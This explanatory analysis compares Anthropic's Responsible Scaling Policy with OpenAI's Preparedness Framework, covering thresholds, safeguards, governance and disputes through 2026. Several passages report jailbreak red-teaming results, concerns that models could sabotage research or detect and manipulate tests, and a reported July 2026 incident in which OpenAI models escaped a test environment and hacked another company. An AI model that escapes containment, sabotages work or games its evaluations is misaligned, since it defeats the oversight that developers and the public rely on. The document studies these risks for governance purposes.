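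Anthropic itself listed the weaknesses of this evidence. People had attacked earlier classifiers, while the ones it deployed were smaller and tuned to interrupt fewer innocent users. The public challenge concerned chemical weapons, which the deployed classifiers did not yet cover. Its bounty scheme had also found a few jailbreaks that might have worked, for which it had found remedies. Its safeguards were weaker against attackers who needed only a little help, though it thought such attackers were less likely. Overall, it expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten.

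That estimate gives outsiders something to check, but Anthropic made it after building the safeguards and had never promised a particular rate. Under the wording of version 1.0, a critic might have argued that four successful universal jailbreaks meant the safeguards had failed the test, although they defeated a different version of the classifiers. Under version 2.2, the same result was evidence of success because it showed such jailbreaks were rare and hard to find.

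Anthropic published less evidence that it met the security standard. It matched its measures to each criterion, pointed to recognised certifications and outside audits, and described simulated attacks by expert testers without publishing the results. It also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls as work still to do. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on both standards. They then had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic set up to oversee the company, but no outsider had to agree that the safeguards were sufficient.

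The classifiers improved after the release. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that adds less than a fortieth as much computation as a more basic design in the same paper. Testers spent over 1,700 hours on the successor and related systems, and none found a universal jailbreak that consistently produced highly detailed answers to all the target questions.

### The change on insiders

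On 14 May 2025, eight days before it announced ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard. The earlier version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats Anthropic had to guard against. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state was behind them, and defined them as people who have access to systems that process the weights or who can request it for a limited time. Anthropic still had to guard against employees with no such access.

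Anthropic gave a reason for each of the two thresholds that then required ASL-3 security. For weapons, it feared that large numbers of people could use an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft. The few employees able to steal the weights added little to that risk. For the threshold at which a model could do the work of a junior AI researcher, it feared that the model would sabotage the company's work, which does not require anyone to steal the model.

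Critics doubted that the group was small, since Anthropic had not published how many employees could request access or which systems counted. They also pointed out that criminal gangs often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that cannot withstand a dishonest employee may be less safe from the gangs that the standard still covered. The requirement for a second person's approval partly answers this objection, because one hijacked account is not enough. Critics also questioned the argument about AI research, because rivals and criminals would have strong reasons to steal a model that could do a researcher's work, and a stolen copy could end up with people who take no precautions.

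The change also opened a gap with RAND's scale, whose SL3 is supposed to stop disgruntled insiders. Some critics suspected that Anthropic had lowered the requirement because it could not meet the old one in time. Anthropic said in its announcement that it would keep improving its "mitigations against more sophisticated insider threats", so that work was unfinished. This does not show that the company would have failed the earlier wording, which already excluded some insiders, and outsiders cannot settle the question without an independent audit against the old text. The company's reasoning about weapons is plausible, but it would have been more persuasive if Anthropic had published it months before the standard had to be applied.

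### Did the list speed up the work?

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) counts the policy's effect as a "forcing function", something that makes people act by a deadline, among its past successes. The sequence of events fits that claim. When Anthropic made the 2023 commitment, almost anyone could find a universal jailbreak for any leading model. The company had to solve that problem before it could release an ASL-3 model, and it had a tested defence ready when the first candidate arrived. It had also started on the security measures it named in 2023 well before it needed them. However, there is no comparison case, and a company worried about bioweapons might have built much of this anyway.

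The list of controls probably mattered less than the fixed target and the ban on releasing a model without meeting it. The 2023 policy mentioned classifiers only as one possible kind of automated detection, and neither it nor the October 2024 plans included the limits on outgoing data. Named controls were most useful for ordinary security work, such as approval by a second person, where good practice was already known.

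Although Anthropic had fixed its response in advance, it still had to judge whether a model had crossed a threshold. In February 2026, while version 2.2 of its policy was still in force, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for doing a junior researcher's work. It conceded that ruling this out had become difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Similar doubt about weapons had led it to treat Opus 4 as though that model had crossed the threshold. It did not do this for Opus 4.6, but still published a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had promised when it released the previous model. Two weeks later it replaced the policy.

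## What does Anthropic's policy require since its 2026 rewrite?

Since 24 February 2026, Anthropic has no longer promised to halt whenever its safeguards fall short of what a model needs. Its rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy contains plans that the company expects to carry out whatever its rivals do. It also contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic will not commit to following alone. Anthropic amended the policy four times between April and July. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, was still current in November, when the company announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research.

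Anthropic attributes the rewrite to a collective action problem. Earlier versions promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what other developers did. It now argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic also stopped listing safeguards for future capability levels, which it now calls "overly rigid", and uses the ASL labels only for protections already in place.

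### Four thresholds, each with two responses

The core of the policy is a table in which each row gives a threshold, Anthropic's own plan, and a recommendation for every frontier developer. Each recommendation is that a developer should make a "strong argument" that a particular catastrophe is unlikely, which is in effect a safety case. Anthropic also lists measures that the argument would probably have to include. The grades below use the earlier five-step scale, from named controls (1) to "appropriate" measures (5).

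| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Grade | Recommendation for the industry | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon: a model significantly helps people with basic technical training | Keep the ASL-3 protections or stronger ones | 1 | Strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more dangerous | 4 |
| New chemical or biological weapons: a model can stand in for scarce world-class experts | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more kinds of use; advise policymakers | 1, but with open scope | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND's SL4 | 4 |
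| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings: a widely trusted model could plausibly commit sabotage | Report on abilities, monitoring and risk | 5 | Strong argument that models will not carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much likelier | 4 |
| Automated research: AI can replace large research teams or dramatically speed up their work | Security research, logging, alignment assessments, better jailbreak testing | Mixed, from 1 to 5 | Strong argument covering states, insiders and the models themselves, probably with security near SL4 | 4 |

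Anthropic's plan for known weapons is the most specific. It includes filters "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", which it launched with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic published test results for those filters, so outsiders know roughly what that minimum is, but only the company can compare the old and new filters directly. Anthropic adds that "specifics may change". The table has no row for radiological or nuclear weapons, which the older CBRN thresholds covered.

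Even a promise this specific is hard to check from outside. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that it had not run its bioweapon classifiers on conversations with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. This affected 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap began under the old policy and continued for weeks under the new one. After discovering it, Anthropic raised its risk rating for known weapons, though to no higher than "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

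Anthropic defines the threshold for new weapons more precisely than its response. A model crosses the threshold if it would enable a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs from leading programmes to do everything from designing an agent to spreading it, when the team would otherwise have had to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The resulting weapon must have the potential to do at least as much harm as COVID-19. For such a model, Anthropic plans to apply protections as strong as ASL-3 to "the most likely vectors". For the industry, however, it thinks the same threshold probably calls for SL4, which, unlike ASL-3, is meant to keep out governments.

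Anthropic has not committed to SL4, even as a recommendation. It writes that security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" would likely be appropriate, depending on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. Developers inside such a regime would not have to guard their weights against one another, so the right level of security could fall if rivals joined.

The threshold for misaligned AI depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. A model moderately skilled at subterfuge might meet the threshold if a company relied on it heavily and gave it access to sensitive systems, for instance to help train its successor. Anthropic names no safeguard of its own for this threshold. It promises to describe its monitoring and the level of risk, and it expects to meet the industry recommendation, but it doesn't guarantee this because models may learn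 to detect and manipulate tests. The recommendation would require only "some combination" of measures such as code review, restrictions on what models can reach inside the company, and evidence that the models lack the propensity to deceive.

The table sets no deadline for any of Anthropic's four plans, and none of the plans bars the company from training or releasing a model in the meantime. Of the six points that decide whether a response is specified in advance, the table covers the measures best, at least for known weapons, and timing worst.

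### Two situations in which Anthropic must still delay

Appendix A of the policy contains what remains of the halt commitment. The remaining commitment applies only to "highly capable" models, meaning those Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automated AI research.

Anthropic must delay development and deployment if it has developed a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon. The delay must last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

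Anthropic must also delay if its competitors are careful and it is lagging behind them on safety. This requirement applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic must then wait until it can match or exceed what those competitors do to reduce risk. If only one competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, the company promises "a significant effort" to catch up but not necessarily a delay.

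These cases leave a large gap, because Anthropic has no duty to wait if several companies are close together and one of them is careless or merely secretive. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either case applies. Since the duty arises only on "clear" or "strong" evidence about other companies, uncertainty about them favours continuing. Under version 2.2, uncertainty about a model's abilities counted against release.

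In April 2026, after readers had questioned the wording of the rewrite, Anthropic added a statement that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks a pause appropriate. The policy now says the company "would strongly consider" pausing in cases Appendix A does not cover. Anthropic described this as a clarification, and nothing of substance did change. A company can always choose to pause, and this part of the policy names no event that would require Anthropic to do so.

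### Which parts bind the company

Anthropic publishes its detailed plans for security, alignment, safeguards and policy in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap. It says the Roadmap's goals are "not hard commitments but rather public goals" on which it will openly grade its progress. It may change them, although it will try not to lower a goal simply because it has failed to reach it. The company hopes that the embarrassment of missing a public goal will push its teams to do work that competes with commercial priorities. In April, Anthropic reported that it had met two goals by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards.

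Risk Reports are a firmer obligation. Anthropic must publish one every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal model it judges to pose significantly greater risk than those it has already reported on. At a minimum, this includes any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. In each report, Anthropic must describe the safeguards in place, state whether it believes it has crossed a threshold, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Where relevant, it must also say whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry. Anthropic may decline to follow these recommendations, but having to disclose this gives them some force.

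The safeguards described in a Risk Report are only partly binding. Anthropic promises either to act as the report describes or to "track and report" noteworthy departures. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the report is adequate and what to do next. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead rests largely on the risk that other developers already impose.

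The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that a reader could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. Reviewers then receive a version with only legally necessary deletions, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They may not have a financial interest in the company, and the Trust has had to approve their selection since April. The Trust can also demand a review. Reviewers can criticise a report in public, but they cannot stop Anthropic from training or releasing a model.

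Anthropic has sought reviews before the policy required them. METR (2026) reviewed the section of the February Risk Report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR found the evidence inadequate. Part of it came from a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests of the model.

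The Trust had not asked for an external review of the August report, as Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, but METR reviewed two sections of it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, though it did neither. These terms gave the reviewers less independence than the policy's terms would have. Under the policy, reviewers must keep confidential information private but may otherwise publish what they like.

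### What counts as automated AI research

The last threshold in the table concerns AI that could speed up research in fields where rapid progress might threaten international security. For now, Anthropic tests for this only in AI research. It considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably comes from automation.

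Dramatic acceleration means that Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the normal rate. The normal rate is either the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI or the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is faster. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

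In Anthropic's example of the doubling, a developer's computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so its effective compute grows ninefold. At double that rate, the developer would get two normal years of growth in one, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). If its computing power still only tripled, its algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient (3 × 3 × 3), which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one year.

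The researchers themselves would have to speed up by even more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates about ten times, though she stresses that this is very uncertain. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted evidence. In her simple model, researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so discoveries increase with the square root of labour. Making discoveries two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour, and she raises this to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

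If she is roughly right, AI is already doing the equivalent of most of the research labour by the time a developer meets the threshold, and safeguards that the developer starts building then will be late. Anthropic writes in the policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger lighter versions of the same safeguards, but version 3.4 contains none.

Anthropic has also changed its definition of the threshold. The February version described compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, which could mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant progress. In July, it added that steady or slowing progress would not meet the threshold, even if it were dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. Anthropic wants to identify "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement",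 in which AI keeps accelerating its own development, and admits that this has proved difficult to define. Both changes made the threshold clearer, but the July change also excluded a case that readers of the earlier text might have counted as meeting it.

### How Anthropic came to announce the crossing

In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put Anthropic's central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, which had read the private version, calculated from one of its indicators that progress was 1.97 times the earlier rate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),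 METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the threshold had already been crossed by then.

METR published that review on 5 November together with a broader study. Its staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks without payment from the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and analysing internal data on models, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their estimate that scores on an internal index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowered the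 figure to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI.

A threshold of exactly two falls in the middle of that range, so the measurements alone could not settle whether Anthropic had crossed it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. METR also saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further, which bears on the last condition in Anthropic's definition. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too.

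Anthropic made the announcement in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the wording changed. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had occurred in the past and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had determined that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

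The day before, Anthropic had written in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, although it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the definition covers expected progress as well as a single model's abilities. Acting on expectations is also more cautious, since benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished, but it leaves outsiders unable to check the judgement. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR was not allowed to publish the forecasts it saw.

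### What the crossing required

For the moment when it meets this threshold, Anthropic's plan is to:

- complete "moonshot" research projects that look for unconventional ways to protect its systems from the world's best-resourced attackers;
- keep central logs of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by employees or models, and training that departs from the company's published principles for Claude;
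- assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by studying their internal workings, and test its auditing methods by trying to defeat them;
- improve its own testers until they find jailbreaks better than all the participants in its bounty schemes combined;
- publish Risk Reports on all of this, subject to review by at least one outside party.

The logging is a named control that an auditor with access could verify. The goal for jailbreak testers includes a measure of success, which is rare in any framework, although Anthropic would make the comparison itself. For the security projects, Anthropic commits to effort but not to a level of protection.

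It is unclear how binding the list is. Anthropic introduces it with "We will", but says in a footnote that the column only summarises commitments from the rest of the policy and related documents, including the Roadmap, whose goals are not hard commitments.

Crossing the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop training, withhold a model, reach SL4 or get anyone's approval to continue. Version 2.2 required security against theft by states at this point, but the policy now only recommends it for the industry.

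Appendix A could still have required a delay, since it also covers a company that is about to develop a highly capable model. The requirement would have applied only if Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor was close behind, or strong evidence that all close competitors had contained the risk. In August, before the November determination, Anthropic had stated that no pause was needed if it followed the safeguards in its Risk Report. However, the policy lets the company depart from those safeguards as long as it reports noteworthy changes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October filing as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone and claiming that the company would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to improve AI.

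In the November filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, and that further reports would follow. It also warned investors that parts of its work might become "difficult for any individual or group of humans to understand and control". The planned logs are supposed to reduce this danger. Two days later, Zinner had found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

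The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027, six months after the last, and the policy may not require an outside review of it. Anthropic promises one in its list of plans, and it intended the threshold and the term "highly capable" to mean the same thing. But the binding rule applies only if the report covers a *model* that Anthropic has concluded crosses the threshold. In November, Anthropic made its determination about the pace of its research and denied that its newest model qualified.

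## What does OpenAI's framework require at its High and Critical thresholds?

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two thresholds, High and Critical. When a model reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases the model. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. When a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it meets a condition whose exact meaning is unclear. Anthropic no longer promises to halt development at a named threshold.

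OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and version 2 in April 2025. In May 2026, it added a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new laws, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

### The beta's scores

In the beta version of its framework, OpenAI (2023) planned to score its models' risk as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. It would score each model twice, once without safeguards, trying to find the worst the model could do, and once with them. OpenAI could deploy a model only if the score with safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was high or below.

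If a model without safeguards could help someone who had taken an introductory biology course make a known biological weapon, it would score high. OpenAI could continue training it but could not release it until safeguards brought the score down to medium. If a model connected to laboratory equipment could make such a weapon with no human help, it would score critical. OpenAI would have to bring the score down to high before making the model any more capable, but could continue work that made it safer.

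OpenAI based its security requirements on a model's score without safeguards, because someone who stole the model would not keep the safeguards. It promised to harden its security by the time a model scored high, but listed only measures that this "might require", such as restricting access to a named set of people.

The rules on release and development were outcome standards with a test, the third grade on the five-step scale, but the test was poor. It consisted of rerunning the capability tests on the safeguarded model, which usually refuses direct requests for dangerous help and so scores low even if a jailbreak would get the same help out of it. Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety policies, makes this objection in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI had come to the same view and dropped the test, calling it a "flawed approach" in the change log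 to version 2.

OpenAI also dropped the beta framework's commitment to have qualified independent parties audit its evaluations, which Stein-Perlman says the company had ignored. Under version 2, outsiders test a model or its safeguards only if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it. He calls the new wording weaker but more honest.

### What High triggers in version 2

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed the low and medium levels and reduced the tracked categories to three. OpenAI moved persuasion to its other policies and put nuclear and radiological weapons on a list of risks that need more research. For each remaining category, the framework describes the capability that counts as High and the protection required at that level.

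| Category | A model reaches High if it... | What OpenAI then requires |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | gives people with basic technical training meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | Security meeting the High standard; safeguards against misuse meeting the High standard before external release |
| Cybersecurity | removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | The same, plus safeguards against misalignment meeting the High standard for large-scale internal use |
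| AI self-improvement | has as much effect as giving every OpenAI researcher of 2024 a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Security meeting the High standard |

The framework clearly bars OpenAI from releasing the model until safeguards against misuse are sufficient, but it is less clear about what triggers them. Stein-Perlman points out that the biological threshold could mean helping 0.01% of novices or all of them. He also wishes that a model able to speed up OpenAI's own research would trigger safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts contrary to its developers' intentions. At High, only the cybersecurity category triggers those safeguards.

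### What "meeting High standard" means

OpenAI's framework sets out its High standard in Appendix C, which says that safeguards against misuse should "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The main text already uses that phrase, so the appendix doesn't clarify how much protection is enough. Stein-Perlman calls the standard "super vague" and says the same sentence would fit any level of dangerous capability.

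Appendix C is more informative about the kind of argument OpenAI expects to make. For every plausible known route to severe harm, the company must establish at least one of three claims about malicious users:

- They cannot get the dangerous help, because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks.
- Monitoring will stop or catch them before they do an unacceptable amount of harm.
- The people who have access will not use it to cause severe harm.

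OpenAI gives examples of safeguards that could support each claim, such as removing dangerous knowledge from the training data, banning accounts and checking customers' identities. It also suggests ways to measure them, including how much effort testers need to find a jailbreak and how quickly the company fixes one. It sets no required result for any of these measures, and says the examples are not "a definitive checklist" of what it will apply to a given launch.

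The standard for misalignment works the same way, with five possible claims. OpenAI can argue that the model cannot act autonomously, that its values keep it from causing harm, that it reliably follows instructions that rule out harm, that human and AI overseers would catch it, or that the system gives it no means of doing damage. Some of the suggested evidence is weak. Stein-Perlman objects to relying on behavioural tests, or on the good record of earlier models, because a model that wanted to subvert its safeguards could behave well in tests and misbehave only rarely afterwards.

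OpenAI is firmer about security. It says it "will require" practices including multi-factor authentication, access logs, multi-person approval for changes to critical infrastructure, staff on call around the clock and regular outside audits. However, the appendix's introduction warns that the safeguards are only illustrative, and this appears to cover the security controls too. Unlike Anthropic in its ASL-3 standard, OpenAI does not say which kinds of attacker it means to keep out, and it does not refer to RAND's levels. An auditor could therefore confirm that the controls exist without learning whether they would stop a criminal gang.

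On the five-step scale, the security standard is mostly grade 1, while the standards for misuse and misalignment are grade 4, meaning they state an outcome but no test for it. OpenAI promises to add the test when it selects safeguards for a release. It must then choose a way to measure each safeguard and an "efficacy threshold" for it to reach. However, OpenAI sets the threshold itself, when it already has a model it wants to release, and has not promised to publish the threshold.

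OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards on the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, a model for writing software released on 5 February 2026. One of its main safeguards was a second AI model that reads requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, it caught 78% of the dangerous requests and 89% of the dangerous answers. Testers who spent 1,375 hours attacking it with earlier versions of the model submitted 21 jailbreaks. Six worked on all six test requests, and another 14 worked on at least four. The UK's AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours, which succeeded on 78% of a set of prohibited requests when each could be retried up to 200 times.

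OpenAI decided to fix these jailbreaks after the release rather than delay it. It argued that they were hard to find, that its monitoring could still detect people who used them, and that it could respond quickly to any that became public. The argument may be right, because the blocking model was only one of several layers of safeguards. But OpenAI had not published a figure for how many jailbreaks were too many, so outsiders could not say that the safeguards had failed.

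### Who decides that safeguards are sufficient

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews a report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones. It must try to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. OpenAI calls this role "Leadership".

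Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, can accept whatever risk remains, and can decide without the group's participation. Changes to the framework go through the same process. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information, and the board can reverse a decision but doesn't need to approve it first. Anthropic likewise left the ASL-3 decision to its own executives.

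*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) criticizes this discretion and describes the framework as "materially nothing more than a PDF file". It sorts the framework's provisions into those that demand, request, encourage or allow action by the company. On this reading, the framework requests evaluation of a small minority of AI risks, demands evaluation of none, and does not guarantee the staff, time or independence that an evaluation needs. It also allows the chief executive to deploy dangerous models unilaterally, and it requests rather than demands board oversight.

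OpenAI's text directly supports the finding about the chief executive, which means that someone inside the company can set aside every safeguard in the framework. However, "guarantee" is a demanding standard that few voluntary policies would meet. One of the critique's examples, OpenAI's release of its o1 model with a medium rating for persuasion, is out of date for version 2. That rating came from the beta, and version 2 has neither a medium level nor a persuasion category. The remark about the PDF predates a California law, in force since January 2026, that requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

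### If a rival is careless

OpenAI may also lower its requirements because of what another company does. Under the marginal-risk clause in version 2, OpenAI can adjust its safeguards if it has rigorously confirmed that another developer released a model with High or Critical ability and without comparable protection. It must then meet three conditions:

- It assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
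- It acknowledges publicly that it is making the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Stein-Perlman, who is otherwise harsh about version 2, approves of this clause. He doesn't trust OpenAI to stay ahead of its rival on safety, but he thinks the company's promise to announce the change and provide evidence is useful. He adds that the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate.

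The third condition sets a low standard because it compares OpenAI's safeguards with those of the careless company. If that company's filters stopped half of all dangerous requests, OpenAI could satisfy the condition by stopping slightly more than half. The first condition therefore has to provide most of the protection, and OpenAI itself assesses whether it is met.

When the advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release, it must also consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", including the safeguards other developers have applied. OpenAI could therefore conclude that modest safeguards are sufficient because similar models are already available, without invoking the marginal-risk clause or making a public announcement.

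### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's cybersecurity clause requires High-standard safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it treated the model as High but did not apply this requirement. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore California's AI safety law, but OpenAI disputes this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

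OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only when High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it would make the intended meaning clearer in future versions.

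The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the framework's column describing the risk, where OpenAI explains that a model with both abilities could get around the company's technical controls and so undermine its efforts to manage every other danger. The column listing the required safeguards contains no such condition. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

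The plainest reading of the table favours the Midas Project, but Stein-Perlman had noted ten months earlier that the text was unclear and that the safeguards against misalignment might apply only to models that also had long-range autonomy. Another table in the framework modestly supports OpenAI's reading, because it proposes a report on misalignment safeguards as a "potential response" when a model with long-range autonomy is also High in any category. OpenAI could have settled the question by amending the framework before the release. Instead, it did so in a note to the model's safety documentation, choosing the reading under which it had complied.

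Even on the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could have complied by showing that the model cannot act autonomously, which is one of the five claims that satisfy the misalignment standard. But OpenAI conceded that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and was relying on proxies. It also conceded that its monitoring of internal use, which reviewed the model's actions only afterwards, would not have been adequate for a report on the safeguards for internal deployment.

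The evidence about the model's autonomy was mixed. Irregular, an outside security company, tested the model on tasks that required planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks, and it solved none of them. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. OpenAI wrote that the model's results in simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

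OpenAI treated its uncertainty about GPT-5.3-Codex's cybersecurity and long-range autonomy in opposite ways. It had no definitive evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity, but applied the safeguards against misuse because it could not rule this out. It could not firmly rule out long-range autonomy either, but it relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, and did not apply the extra safeguards. A clause stating who must prove what would have prevented this inconsistency.

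OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation. The argument resumed in July 2026, after two of OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The models had reportedly worked independently for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the model responsible clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, 2026).

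### What ends the halt at Critical

The Critical thresholds describe abilities with no ready precedent. In biology, a model reaches the threshold if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological weapon from start to finish without human intervention. In cybersecurity, a model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. In the beta, the first cyber test covered "all software projects", so version 2 made the threshold easier to reach. Johnston told Nolan that "all severity levels" was still open to dispute, because it might require a model to have found the most severe kinds of flaw, such as those that give an attacker deep control of an operating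 system.

For AI research, a model is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is much lower, at a doubling of the rate of progress. OpenAI describes its speed test as a lagging indicator. At its example pace of four weeks per generation, the company could produce about three new generations in three months before it could be sure that it had to halt.

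At the Critical threshold, OpenAI's framework requires the same response in all three categories, which is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has "specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard. Taken literally, this clause lets OpenAI end the halt by writing the standard down, without building anything. The cybersecurity wording supports this reading, since it refers to specifying "security controls standards".

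OpenAI partly closes this gap elsewhere in the framework, where it requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of Critical models during development, whether or not it plans to release them. The more defensible reading is therefore that OpenAI must write a Critical standard before it resumes work and have adequate safeguards in place while the work continues. OpenAI still judges adequacy by whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the same people decide this as at High.

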